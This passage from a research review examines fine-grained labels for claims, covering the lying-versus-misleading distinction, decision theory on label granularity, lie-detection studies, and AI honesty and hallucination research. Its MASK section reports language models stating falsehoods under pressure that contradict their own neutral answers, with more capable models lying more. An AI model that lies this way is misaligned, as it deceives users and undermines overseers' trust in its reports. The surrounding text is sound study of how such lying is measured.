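Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recommend keeping the whole distribution of answers and testing whether models can predict it. A claim might then be labeled 60% inference and 40% embellishment. A later version of AmbiFC took this approach, training models on the spread of labels that the first version had collapsed. The drawback is that estimating the spread for each claim takes many raters.

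A spread also preserves mistakes. In the preprints example, "entailment" would make up a quarter of the answers, even though the rater who chose it later rejected it. Someone who sees a 75% to 25% split can't tell whether a quarter of readers interpret the text differently or a quarter of the raters made a mistake. VariErr's second round of judgements helps with this, but it took each annotator about 15 hours, on top of about 26 for the first round.

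Another option is to change the claim. *Dis2Dis* (Staliunaite and Vlachos, 2025) argues that a system should explain an ambiguous claim instead of forcing a label on it. The task is to edit the claim to spell out one interpretation that the evidence clearly supports. For example, "the legal drinking age is 18" could become "the legal drinking age in the United Kingdom is 18". This works better for claims that are missing a detail than for claims where readers differ over how strong an inference has to be.

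### Letting a model propose errors

Raters sometimes disagree because one notices a problem that another overlooks. A language model can reduce this kind of disagreement by listing possible errors for people to confirm or reject. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, used this method on summaries that earlier annotators had checked. It raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131 and revealed at least one error in 128 of the 500 summaries previously labelled consistent.

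To test the procedure, two annotators worked on the same 150 examples. They agreed on 88%, with a kappa of 0.73. This is good agreement, but they were responding to a model's suggestions, which is easier than finding errors unaided. The researchers also removed 181 examples, 11% of the total at that stage, because annotators couldn't decide whether the suggested errors were real. These examples are the most relevant to whether a claim can be truly ambiguous.

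A model can also lead annotators to overlook some kinds of error. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested four large models from 2024 on the finished dataset, the errors the models missed most often were details that were true but absent from the source. For example, a summary named the asteroid Ryugu when the article said only "an asteroid". In a follow-up analysis, the researchers replaced true details that had escaped detection with false ones, and GPT-4o caught 88% of these. Unless newer models have overcome this weakness, two annotators who rely on a model's list of possible errors will tend to agree in accepting true but unsupported details, because neither was asked to check them.

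## When could a finer label improve a judgement about honesty?

Two annotators can agree perfectly on a claim's grade without knowing whether the writer was honest. A finer grade can still be useful evidence about honesty if the person using it allows for how often the grade is wrong. Someone who takes the grade at face value may do better with a plain "unsupported" label.

### False, misleading and dishonest

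Raters grade a claim by comparing it with evidence, but whether the speaker is lying depends on what the speaker believes. A writer who misreads the pump note and reports two failures has made a false claim honestly. Another writer wrongly remembers that the pump passed every test but wants to hurt the supplier, and so reports one failure. That claim is true and the note supports it, but the writer was trying to lie.

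The philosopher Jennifer Saul examines the difference between lying and misleading in *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* (2012). By Saul's definition, as quoted in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, people lie if they say something they believe is false and think they are vouching for its truth. Slips of the tongue, metaphor, exaggeration and irony don't count. The statement doesn't have to be false, although Saul offers an optional extra condition that it must be.

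A speaker can mislead someone without saying anything they believe to be false. Saul's example is Bill Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship." If the relationship was over by then, the sentence was literally true, but it suggested that there had never been one.

Saul argues that misleading is not, in general, morally better than lying. One opposing view is that misled listeners are partly responsible because they drew the false conclusion themselves. Saul replies that a mugger is no less guilty if the victim was careless. The reviewer doubts the comparison, because a mugging victim needn't do anything to be mugged, whereas a misled listener has to form a belief. If Saul is right, a grader who checks only what a claim literally states can miss misleading claims that are as bad as lies.

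### Lying as a matter of degree

Ordinary speakers don't use "lie" as strictly as Saul does. In 1981, the linguists Coleman and Kay proposed that a typical lie has three elements: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. They wrote eight short stories, one for each combination of present and absent elements. According to Adha's doctoral dissertation, 71 native speakers of American English judged the stories, and 67 gave usable answers.

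Respondents said whether the character had lied and how sure they were that others would agree. Coleman and Kay combined the two answers into a score from 1 (confidently not a lie) to 7 (confidently a lie). In 19 pairs of stories, one story has all the elements of the other and at least one more. In every such pair, most respondents gave the story with more elements the higher score, according to the conclusion quoted in hellog's *「嘘」のプロトタイプ意味論* (2016), a Japanese blog post about the study. The speaker's belief mattered most, then the intention to deceive, and actual falsity mattered least.

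The scores support the idea that lying comes in degrees, but they also measure people's confidence. "Can't say" counts as 4, so an average near 4 could mean that people thought the statement was partly a lie, or that they were unsure whether it was a lie.

The order of importance also varies between languages. Adha (2020), in *Indonesians do not believe in lying*, repeated the study with 102 Indonesian speakers, using lightly adapted stories. Four of the stories show the difference.

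| Story | False | Believed false | Meant to deceive | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man denies eating a cake that he ate | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6.89 |
| A nurse mixes up two patients' operations | Yes | No | No | 4.59 |
| A girl says she is ill to avoid a test, and it turns out that she is | No | Yes | Yes | 3.27 |
| A woman who has seen her ex-boyfriend is asked if she has, and says only that he has been ill | No | No | Yes | 3.22 |

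The Indonesian respondents rated the nurse's mistake as more of a lie than the girl's attempt to deceive her mother. Earlier studies that Adha cites found the opposite, with scores between 1.94 and 2.97 for the nurse and between 4.67 and 5.95 for the girl. The seriousness of the nurse's mistake may have raised the Indonesian score, and some respondents thought she was pretending to know. But studies of Japanese, Tzeltal and Mopan speakers also found that falsity mattered most. Researchers who ask people whether a writer "lied" should therefore define the word, because otherwise some people will answer only whether the claim was false.

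### Measuring belief separately

To tell a lie from a mistake, a researcher needs evidence of what the speaker believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) collected such evidence about language models using 1,500 test cases. Each case concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

1. A prompt puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to state something false.
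2. Neutral prompts ask the model about the same fact three times. If it is a yes/no matter, two indirect questions check that the answers are consistent.
3. Another model converts each response into a definite answer, such as "above 5%", or records that there isn't one.
4. A program compares the answer under pressure with the neutral answer, and counts a mismatch as a lie.

Evasive responses and cases without a consistent belief go into a separate category. (In one type of case, the prompt itself supplies the facts, so the neutral questions are unnecessary.)

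Among 27 models from early 2025 or before, those trained with more computing power tended to give more accurate neutral answers (rank correlation 0.87) but to score lower on honesty, defined as the share of cases without a lie (rank correlation −0.60). Someone who checked only the neutral answers could have mistaken these models' knowledge for honesty.

The method for detecting lies is reasonably reliable. In a sample of 150 cases, its verdicts matched those based on hand labels 86.4% of the time. In another check, the researchers asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether its earlier statement was true. GPT-4o's answers agreed with the method's verdicts in 83.6% of the cases classed as honest or lying.

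"Belief" here means only what a model consistently answers when nothing pushes it to lie. The researchers built the intention to mislead into the situations instead of measuring it. They deliberately tested only for false statements, so a model that misled people by leaving something out could still get a perfect score.

### Why an ideal user can't lose from finer labels

A reader often has only the claim and its grade. The grade is evidence of dishonesty if dishonest writers produce claims with that grade more often than honest writers do. Decision theory addresses whether a finer grade is better evidence.

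In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) defined one source of evidence as more informative than another if it allows the user to do at least as well in every decision problem.

A fine label is always at least as informative as the same label after merging. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, give a short argument for this. Let the matrix κ₂ contain the probability of each fine label given the truth, and let κ₁ contain the same probabilities for the merged label. Merging is an extra step λ, applied after the fine label:

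κ₁ = λκ₂

Someone who has the fine label can merge it themselves, by treating both "inference" and "embellishment" as "unsupported", and then make the same decision as someone who has only the merged label. So the best use of the fine label can't be worse than the best use of the merged one. The reverse is also true, though harder to prove. If one label is at least as good as another for every decision, the other must be a scrambled or merged version of it. In his 1951 paper, Blackwell proved this reverse result only for problems with two possible truths.

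The argument assumes that users know how often each label is wrong and make the best decision given those error rates.

### A worked example

Suppose an editor has 100 unsupported claims, of which 60 are harmless inferences and 40 are embellishments. Accusing the writer over a harmless inference carries a penalty of 1, and missing an embellishment carries a penalty of 2. If the only label is "unsupported", the editor has to treat all the claims alike. Flagging all of them gives a total penalty of 60 and flagging none gives 80, so it is better to flag them all.

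Now suppose a rater labels each claim as an inference or an embellishment and is right with probability a, whichever it is. An editor who flags exactly the claims labelled "embellishment" can expect a cost of

60(1 − a) + 2 × 40(1 − a) = 140(1 − a)

This is less than 60 only if a is above about 0.57.

| Accuracy of the finer label | Cost of following it | Cost of using it optimally |
|---|---|---|
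| 0.50 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.55 | 63 | 60 |
| 0.60 | 56 | 56 |
| 0.80 | 28 | 28 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

At an accuracy of 0.55, the rater would call about 51 claims inferences, but 18 of those would be embellishments. Passing the 51 claims would add a penalty of 36, while flagging them would add 33. An editor who knew the error rate would therefore flag them, for a total penalty of 60, the same as without the finer label. An editor who trusted the label would pass them, for a total penalty of 63.

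The accuracy required depends on how much weight each kind of error carries. If a wrongful accusation had a weight of 5 instead of 1, the best policy without the finer label would be to accuse nobody, for a total loss of 80. Following the finer label would give a loss of 380(1 − a), so it would help only if the accuracy a were above 0.79. Raters' accuracy at this boundary is largely unmeasured (see the earlier section on inferences and embellishments), so an editor may not know whether a label is accurate enough.

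Overall accuracy can also mislead if the rater recognises one kind of claim better than the other. A rater who recognises 95% of the embellishments but only 25% of the inferences is right about 53 of the 100 claims. With the original penalties, following that rater's labels gives a total penalty of 49 (45 for mislabelled inferences and 4 for missed embellishments), which is lower than the total for a rater who is right 60% of the time on both.

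So far, the example has treated every embellishment as an offence. Suppose instead that the editor wants to catch dishonesty, and that half of the 40 embellishments are sincere mistakes. Without the finer label, the best policy is to accuse nobody, which costs 40 because it misses 20 dishonest claims. Accusing the writer of every claim labelled "embellishment" costs

60(1 − a) + 20a + 2 × 20(1 − a) = 100 − 80a

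The label now has to be right more than 75% of the time to help, compared with 57% before. Even a perfect label leaves a loss of 20, because sincere and dishonest embellishments get the same label. To reduce that loss, the editor would need evidence of what the writer believed.

### People who misread labels

An editor who takes an unreliable label at face value overreacts to it. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, shows that overreacting to evidence can leave people worse off than having no evidence, and that the loss can be arbitrarily large if the stakes are high enough.

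Underreacting is safer, because people who move their beliefs in the right direction, but not far enough, never do worse on average than they would with no evidence. But they can do worse with a finer label than with a merged one, as an example from Whitmeyer shows when applied to honesty.

A reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a writer is dishonest. The reader gains 20 by reporting a dishonest writer and loses 30 by reporting an honest one, so a report is worthwhile only if the chance of dishonesty is above 60%. A label has three equally common grades, which should change the reader's estimate to 0%, 62.5% and 87.5%. But the reader moves only half as far from 50% as the evidence warrants, to 25%, 56.25% and 68.75%. The reader therefore reports only writers with the top grade and gains an average of 4.58 per writer graded.

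If the two upper grades are merged, the correct chance for the merged grade is 75%. The reader moves to an estimate of 62.5%, reports all the writers with that grade and gains 5. Merging helps because the reader was wrongly ignoring the middle grade. A reader who used the evidence correctly would gain 5 with either label.

### Costs the theorem leaves out

Blackwell's result doesn't account for the effort of producing labels, but finer grading takes effort. At an accuracy of 0.60, the finer label reduces the editor's loss by 4 over 100 claims, so it isn't worth having if the effort of producing it, measured in the same units, is more than 0.04 per claim.

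The result also comes from comparing a fine label with a merged version of the same ratings. Raters given a shorter list from the start may judge differently. Suppose concentrating on the finer distinction makes a rater pass four of the 40 embellishments as supported. With an accuracy of 0.60 on the remaining claims, the total penalty rises to 60.8 and the fine label's advantage disappears.

The evidence on whether a finer scale affects the quality of judgements is mixed. In the crowd experiment by Roitero and colleagues, workers failed the quality check if they didn't rate an obviously true statement above an obviously false one, or if they spent less than two seconds on a statement. More workers failed with the 0–100 slider than with three levels, even though someone answering at random would pass the comparison more often on the slider, because two statements rarely get the same rating.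 But among workers who passed, the length of the scale did not affect the quality of the judgements.

Raters who notice fewer differences can produce a more useful label. In an example adapted from Rauh and colleagues, an editor has 30 opinions, 30 inferences and 20 embellishments. The editor wants to pass the inferences and flag the embellishments, and either decision is fine for the opinions. One rater marks all the embellishments, 20 inferences and no opinions as suspicious. A second rater can't tell opinions from inferences, and marks all the embellishments, 10 inferences and 10 opinions. If the editor flags every marked claim, the first rater's labels lead to the right decision on 30 of the 50 inferences and embellishments, and the second rater's on 40. This doesn't contradict Blackwell's result, because the second rater's labels are not a merged version of the first rater's.

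Merging grades can also change which models appear dishonest. The MASK results for two models show that this depends heavily on how we group the cases that are neither honest answers nor lies.

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 13.9% | 47.6% |
| Lie | 13.1% | 26.6% |
| Neither | 73.0% | 25.8% |
| Honesty score if "neither" counts as honest | 86.9% | 73.4% |
| Honesty score if "neither" counts as dishonest | 13.9% | 47.6% |
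| Honesty score if "neither" is left out | 51% | 64% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, ranks first of the 32 models on the first of these scores and last on the second. The first is the benchmark's main honesty score, which gives a model credit when it has no consistent belief to contradict. Ren and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis without those cases. Models trained with more computing power still scored lower on honesty, but the correlation was weaker.

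## Do finer labels help people judge honesty?

Experiments on fact-check labels and lie detection give little sign that finer labels make people better judges of honesty, though they test this only indirectly. The fact-check experiments measure whether readers believe a claim, not whether they trust the person who made it. The lie-detection experiments compare judgements of honesty with the truth, and in most of them, simply judging how detailed a statement seemed worked about as well as, or better than, sorting its details into finer categories.

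### Readers shown fact-check ratings

Fact-checkers can publish a correction as text alone or add a graphic that shows where the claim falls between true and false. Amazeen, Thorson and colleagues (2017) compared the two formats in an online experiment, *Correcting political and consumer misperceptions*, and found that the graphic made corrections more effective in some conditions. According to the Institute for Public Relations' summary of the study, the graphic helped with non-political claims but had no effect with political ones, although readers generally preferred corrections that included it.

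Amazeen and colleagues found no sign of the backlash some journalists had feared, in which a blunt rating would make partisans reject the correction or the organisation behind it. Their experiment measured belief in the claim and attitudes to the fact-checker, but not trust in the speaker. It also compared corrections with and without a rating scale, so it can't show whether six grades work better than two.

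Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, varied the wording of the label. In May 2017 they recruited 2,994 Americans online. A control group saw no headlines, and the other 2,561 participants rated the accuracy of nine political headlines, six false and three true, from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). Some of these participants saw no labels. For the others, four of the six false headlines had a label saying either "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" or "Rated false by Snopes.com and PolitiFact".

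| Tag on the false headline | Average rating | Share who found it somewhat or very accurate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.96 | 29% |
| "Disputed" | 1.73 | 19% |
| "Rated false" | 1.62 | 16% |

Tagging headlines "Rated false" reduced belief in them more than tagging them "Disputed" did, and the difference was statistically significant. The size of these effects is uncertain because an earlier study by Pennycook and Rand found that a "Disputed" tag lowered belief by only 3.7 percentage points. Neither tag measurably changed how likely people said they were to share a headline.

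Readers who saw the vaguer tag, "disputed", lowered their ratings about two-thirds as much as those who saw the blunt one. Every tagged headline in this experiment was false, though a smaller drop would make sense if fact-checkers used "disputed" only for claims that are really in doubt. Fact-checkers agree least on middle ratings such as "Half True" or "missing context". To find out how readers interpret these ratings, researchers would have to attach them to claims that deserve them.

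About half of the participants, both among those who saw tags on headlines and those who didn't, first read a general warning about misleading articles. The warning lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones, whereas tags on particular headlines had no measurable effect on belief in the true ones. So only the tags helped readers tell true headlines from false ones.

Clayton and colleagues did not measure whether readers thought the writer of a false headline had lied or made a mistake.

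### Counting details that someone could check

Some lie-detection researchers use a distinction close to the one between verifiable and unverifiable claims. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher introduced the *verifiability approach* in 2014. It assumes that liars want to give plenty of detail because detailed accounts sound honest, but that any detail an investigator can check might expose them. Liars should therefore prefer details that nobody can check.

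Suppose someone says, "We tested the pump at noon, and Dana from the supplier watched." An investigator could ask Dana. If the person says instead that the pump was humming softly, the investigator has nobody to ask and no record to consult.

Coders score a written statement in three steps.

1. They mark each detail about what the person did or perceived, where things were, and when they happened. Feelings and background remarks don't count.
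2. They label a detail verifiable if the person did the activity with someone identifiable, if such a person witnessed it, or if it left a record, such as a card payment or security footage. They label all other details unverifiable.
3. They count the details of each kind.

*The verifiability approach to deception detection* (Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a student's account of buying a sandwich. The student says the person at the counter told them it would take five minutes, which is verifiable because an investigator could identify that person from the place and time. The student's remark about feeling overwhelmed at first doesn't count as a detail at all.

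The coders don't check the details, so one labeled "verifiable" can be false. The label differs from a fact-checker's verdict, which depends on what a search finds.

Agreement between coders was high. After two hours of training, two people independently coded 72 statements without knowing which were lies. Their *intraclass correlation*, a measure of agreement on numbers for which 1 is perfect, was 0.93 for verifiable details and 0.89 for unverifiable ones. The measure compares totals, so if both coders find eight verifiable details in a statement, they agree perfectly on it even if they marked different details. The version the researchers used also ignores a constant difference in strictness between coders. These figures are therefore not comparable with a kappa for individual claims.

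### A large effect that shrank

In the 2014 experiment by Nahari, Vrij and Fisher, some participants stole an exam on a university campus and others went about their normal business. Everyone then claimed to have been doing normal campus activities. When participants knew that an interviewer would look for checkable details, truth tellers gave 17.9 such details on average and liars gave 7.0.

Researchers express such differences as *Cohen's d*, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. Here d was 1.14. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, the chance that a random truth teller scores higher than a random liar is

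P = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A d of 0 gives 50%, and a d of 1.14 gives 79%.

Verschuere and colleagues registered their method and predictions, then repeated this part of the experiment in Amsterdam with 38 truth tellers and 34 liars. The values in the last column are approximate because the counts do not follow a bell curve closely.

| Details counted | Truth tellers' average | Liars' average | d | Chance that a truth teller gives more |
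|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | 7.2 | 3.8 | 0.50 | 64% |
| Unverifiable | 17.6 | 13.8 | 0.38 | 61% |
| All | 24.8 | 17.6 | 0.80 | 71% |

Truth tellers again gave more verifiable details, but the effect was less than half the original size, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.98. One truthful statement contained 43 verifiable details, and without it the interval includes zero. The shorter task may partly explain the smaller effect, since truth tellers had 15 minutes on campus instead of 30 and so had less to report. Fewer than half the participants thought the interviewer was likely to check their details, which would have weakened the liars' dilemma.

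The total number of details distinguished truth tellers from liars better than the number of verifiable details did, as it also did in the original data, where d was 1.56 for all details. By Blackwell's result, an ideal user would lose nothing from having the details sorted into two kinds. But someone who looks only at verifiable details ignores the number of unverifiable ones, and someone who treats unverifiable details as a sign of lying may be wrong, because they may be a sign of honesty. In the Amsterdam sample, truth tellers gave more unverifiable details too, although that difference could be due to chance.

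Two 2021 reviews that combine many experiments find effects close to the replication's. Palena and Caso (2021), in *The Verifiability Approach*, report a difference in verifiable details of 0.42 across 20 comparisons with 1,532 participants, using a measure almost identical to d. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) reports 0.49 across 28 comparisons. The effect was smaller in experiments that rewarded participants for appearing credible, which is a concern because liars outside the laboratory usually have a strong reason to seem credible.

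In these experiments, the useful evidence was the presence of checkable details. Neither review found that liars give more unverifiable details, so an unverifiable detail was not in itself evidence of lying.

The reviews also don't show that verifiability is a better measure than plain detail. Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity*, cite an average d of 0.55 for the total number of details. That average comes from a different set of studies, so we can't conclude much from the small gap between it and the figure for verifiability. Practitioners have told these researchers that total detail is of little use, partly because they can't count every detail in an interview.

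Independent evidence is scarce. According to Verschuere and colleagues, at least one of the approach's three inventors co-authored each of the 13 published studies in an earlier review. They believe their own replication may be the first fully independent one, though Verschuere discloses a long-standing collaboration with two of the inventors.

### What happens when people make the judgement

A difference that trained coders can count helps other people only if they notice it and interpret it correctly. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 64 of the Amsterdam statements. In two experiments with 338 participants in total, people were randomly assigned to rate how truthful, how verifiable or how detailed each statement was. The researchers then classified each statement as true or false by whether its average rating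 was above a cut-off.

| Question | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| How truthful is it? | 50–52% |
| How verifiable is it? | 69–70% |
| How detailed is it? | 65–67% |

People who tried to judge honesty directly did no better than chance, while ratings of verifiability and detail were both informative. The gap between the two ratings was only a few statements out of 64, so asking the more specific question brought little or no benefit.

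These percentages are for averages over several people, so they may overstate how well one person would do. The researchers chose each cut-off using ratings from one experiment and tested it on ratings from the other. Both experiments used the same statements, so the cut-offs might work less well on new ones.

In two later experiments, the participants themselves decided whether each statement was a lie. Some first rated only how detailed it was, while others also rated emotion, unexpected complications, and whether the speaker admitted to gaps in memory. People who rated only detail were right 58.9% of the time in the first of these experiments and 66.4% in the second, compared with 54.3% and 59.1% for people who rated all four cues. Since both groups rated detail, considering the extra cues seems to have made people's judgments less accurate.

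Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated both comparisons with 549 people and found a smaller advantage.

| What participants used | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Detail, with an explicit decision rule | 67.0% |
| Detail, without an explicit rule | 62.4% |
| Four cues | 64.2% |

One cue was better than four only when people also had a rule for turning their rating into a verdict. The rule mattered more than the number of cues. Readers given finer grades might similarly need to know what to conclude from each one, like the editor in the earlier decision example.

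In *Applying the Verifiability Approach to Deception Detection in Alibi Witness Situations* (2020), Vernham, Vrij and colleagues taught members of the public the verifiability distinction. The statements came from 59 pairs of friends. Truthful pairs had walked around a park together, answering questions about it. In lying pairs, one friend had done this alone while the other stole £20 from an office. All the pairs claimed to have been together. Each friend wrote a statement, and then each pair wrote a joint one.

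In this study, a detail supported a pair's account only if it could show that the two people were together. Trained coders' counts of these details separated truthful from lying pairs well for every type of statement. The 57 members of the public learned the definitions, saw marked examples and were told that truth tellers give more checkable details. Each then judged three pairs, reading different statements for each pair.

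| Statements available | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| The joint statement | 79.0% |
| Two individual statements | 40.3% |
| All three | 49.1% |

When judging two individual statements, most people reported looking for consistency, which they took as a sign of honesty. But lying pairs were more consistent than truthful ones, perhaps because liars prepare a story and repeat it while truth tellers rely on memory. The number of checkable details had no clear influence on these judgements, even though people had learned to make that useful distinction.

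The 79% is high for lie detection, but it comes from only 57 decisions. The experiment had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show how much the lesson helped.

### Lies inside true statements

The false witnesses in that experiment had really walked around the park and lied only about who was with them. Researchers call a lie within a mostly true account an *embedded lie*. It resembles an embellishment, except that the speaker always knows it is untrue.

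Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, collected 2,088 statements to study embedded lies. About 1,040 people each wrote a true account of something that had happened to them, such as an operation or a job interview, and a version with lies that would bring them some advantage. For example, someone who had been in hospital might exaggerate the side effects to get more money from an insurer. The writers then copied out up to 20 passages that contained lies and rated how deceptive each one was and how central it was to the story.

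A typical deceptive statement was about two-thirds true. The writers based most of their lies on their own past experiences, and the wording differed very little from the true versions. Loconte and Kleinberg trained Llama-3-8B, a small language model from 2024, to tell the deceptive statements from the true ones. It was right 64% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A newer model might do better, but the task would still be hard because the statements are so similar.

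Smaller studies also suggest that embedded lies don't stand out. Loconte and Kleinberg describe one in which lies inside true accounts were no different in quality from lies inside invented ones. In a follow-up, comparing the suspicious part of a statement with a truthful part did not help detect lies. *The Effect of Embedded Lies on the Verbal Quality of Statements*, a doctoral thesis, suggests this is because liars try to keep the quality of their information consistent between the true and false parts.

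It is difficult to infer dishonesty from a grade for a whole statement, because a label such as "mostly true" could fit both an honest account with a mistake and a deceptive account with one important lie. Grading each claim separately could show where the problem is, but the rater would still need evidence from outside the statement.

Even the writers' own markings may not show exactly which passages are lies. In the Amsterdam replication, Verschuere and colleagues asked participants to highlight the correct details in their own statements. Truth tellers highlighted only 67% of what they had written, probably because the instructions were ambiguous. Research on statements that mix truth and lies is also thin. *A Scoping Review of the Literature on Embedded Truths and Lies* covers 43 studies, but only 11 explicitly asked participants to mix the two.

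### The missing trial

None of these experiments tested whether people judge honesty more accurately when the same claims have fine labels rather than coarse ones. The comparison of one cue with four comes closest, because the researchers assigned judges at random and knew who had lied. But they varied how many features the judges rated themselves, not how finely someone else had graded the claims.

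A direct trial would need claims for which researchers know both the facts and what the writer believed. Loconte and Kleinberg's marked passages could supply the deliberate lies, but the trial would also need reasonable inferences, sincere embellishments and honest mistakes. One group of judges would see only "supported" or "unsupported", and another would see the finer grades. Both would decide whether each writer had been honest.

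The grades would need to come from real raters, mistakes included, because perfect labels would make the finer scheme look better than it would be in practice. A third group could see the fine grades and how often each is wrong. If only that group did better than the people with coarse labels, the finer grades would contain useful information that people can't use without knowing the error rates. The trial would probably need to be large, because the best method in Zickfeld and Elbæk's 549-person experiment beat the four-cue method by less than three percentage points.

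## Do finer labels help in testing and training AI systems?

Developers are better placed than ordinary readers to benefit from finer labels, because they can measure how often each label is wrong and program a fixed response to each one. The clearest benefit so far comes from a separate label for answers of "I don't know". In one set of experiments, training that scored these answers separately from wrong ones more than halved the number of wrong answers. There is much less evidence that separating kinds of unsupported claim helps, because researchers who train on such labels rarely compare them with a plain yes/no label.

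### Choosing which sentences to trust

A developer who can't check every AI-written sentence by hand can accept the ones a detector is most confident about and have people check the rest. Researchers call this *selective prediction* and measure it by *coverage*, the share of sentences the system accepts, and *risk*, the share of accepted sentences that are wrong. A stricter confidence threshold for accepting sentences usually lowers both.

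Ding and colleagues used VeriGray's grades as the measure of confidence, ranked from lowest to highest as contradicting, fabricated, ambiguous, no fact, out-dependent, implicitly supported and explicitly supported. A language model graded each summary sentence, and the system accepted those at or above a chosen grade. GPT-5 with access to web pages gave the best results. When the system accepted over 60% of the sentences, fewer than 4% of those accepted were hallucinations, compared with about 15% of all sentences in the dataset.

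A yes/no label would have been enough for much of that improvement. If GPT-5's two supported grades count as "yes", its published scores imply that it accepted about 84% of the clearly faithful or unfaithful sentences, and that about 5.5% of the accepted sentences were hallucinations. Accepting only the top grade lowers that share to under 4%, but for every 1,000 sentences, people would have to check roughly 240 more to keep out about 22 more hallucinations. This comparison is rough because the two calculations may not cover the same sentences.

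Developers often choose an error rate they can tolerate, then measure how much coverage it allows. *SIEVES* (2026), a study of AI answers to questions about images, reports this "coverage at risk" for error rates from 1% to 30%. Grades are poorly suited to this because they offer only a few thresholds. If 3% of the answers with the top grade are wrong, a developer who needs a 1% error rate has no stricter grade to choose.

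The next table shows how well some of the models detected hallucinations in VeriGray when the grades were reduced to two, faithful and unfaithful. It leaves out sentences that annotators labelled out-dependent, ambiguous or no fact. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on faithful sentences and its accuracy on unfaithful ones.

| Model | Share of hallucinations caught | Share of flags that were correct | Balanced accuracy |
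|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with web pages | 72.0% | 75.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 69.8% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.7% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| Lynx 70B, a specialised detector | 38.7% | 54.2% | 66.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.3% | 90.1% | 60.4% |

The annotators had collected the web pages in the top row while labelling, so a system that had to find its own evidence might do worse. But these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

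All the general-purpose models Ding and colleagues tested were poor at recognising out-dependent and ambiguous sentences. They mostly mislabelled out-dependent sentences as supported, perhaps because they filled in missing information from their own knowledge. Giving GPT-5 web pages made its "out-dependent" labels more accurate, but it still missed most out-dependent sentences. A system that accepts only sentences labelled as supported can therefore still let through claims that depend on outside knowledge. The result for ambiguous sentences is less certain because the dataset has fewer than 21 of them.

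Finer labels can also show a developer what to fix. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of errors in models' reasoning steps, sorts errors into categories. In its part on inference, overreaching claims and misread arguments each made up 34.4% of the errors. *GRACE* argues that a detector with a single yes/no signal would miss this variety. Such a detector could still find every error, but it wouldn't show whether the model needs to read more carefully or claim less.

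### Rewarding different kinds of error

Developers often train language models with human feedback. People compare whole answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. A single score for a long answer doesn't show which sentence was at fault.

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) replaced the single score with three reward models. One checked each part of a sentence for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, one checked each sentence for incorrect or unverifiable facts, and one checked the whole answer for missing information.

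The annotators marked facts that contradicted the source passages separately from facts the passages didn't mention, but the researchers merged the two labels before training. The reward would therefore have treated "the pump failed twice" and the heavy-load claim alike. Pairs of annotators agreed 92% of the time, without correction for chance, on whether a sentence contained either kind of error.

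Human evaluators found fewer factual errors in the new model's answers than in those of a model trained on overall preferences. They also judged the new model's answers more complete on 19.5% of 200 questions and less complete on 9.5%. They rated its overall quality higher on 61 questions (30.5%) and lower on 49 (24.5%), a difference that could easily be chance.

This experiment is good evidence for more specific feedback in general. It can't show how much the error categories contributed, because the new rewards also marked where each error was. The reward model for facts classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, and many of its mistakes were on sentences that heavily reworded the source, where it is also hardest to tell an inference from an embellishment.

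### A separate score for "I don't know"

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best choice under right/wrong grading. The paper finds that the vast majority of popular evaluations use such grading. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) names several, including the science test GPQA and the coding test SWE-bench.

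Kalai and colleagues add that right/wrong grading gives no credit for leaving out a dubious detail, so it could encourage embellishment too. Their proof concerns a test-taker's best strategy and doesn't show how strongly real models respond to this incentive.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested the response by training the same models with two reward schemes.

| Answer | Two-way reward | Three-way reward |
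|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1 | +1 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1 |

During training, the model writes several answers to each question, and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a group contains one "I don't know" and one wrong answer. With the two-way reward, both score −1, so the algorithm favors neither. With the three-way reward, the average is −0.5, and the algorithm reinforces the abstention. If a group contains an abstention and a correct answer, the abstention scores below average and becomes less likely. The model therefore learns to abstain mainly on questions it can't answer.

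The next table gives average results on four sets of factual questions for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, which could consult retrieved documents.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
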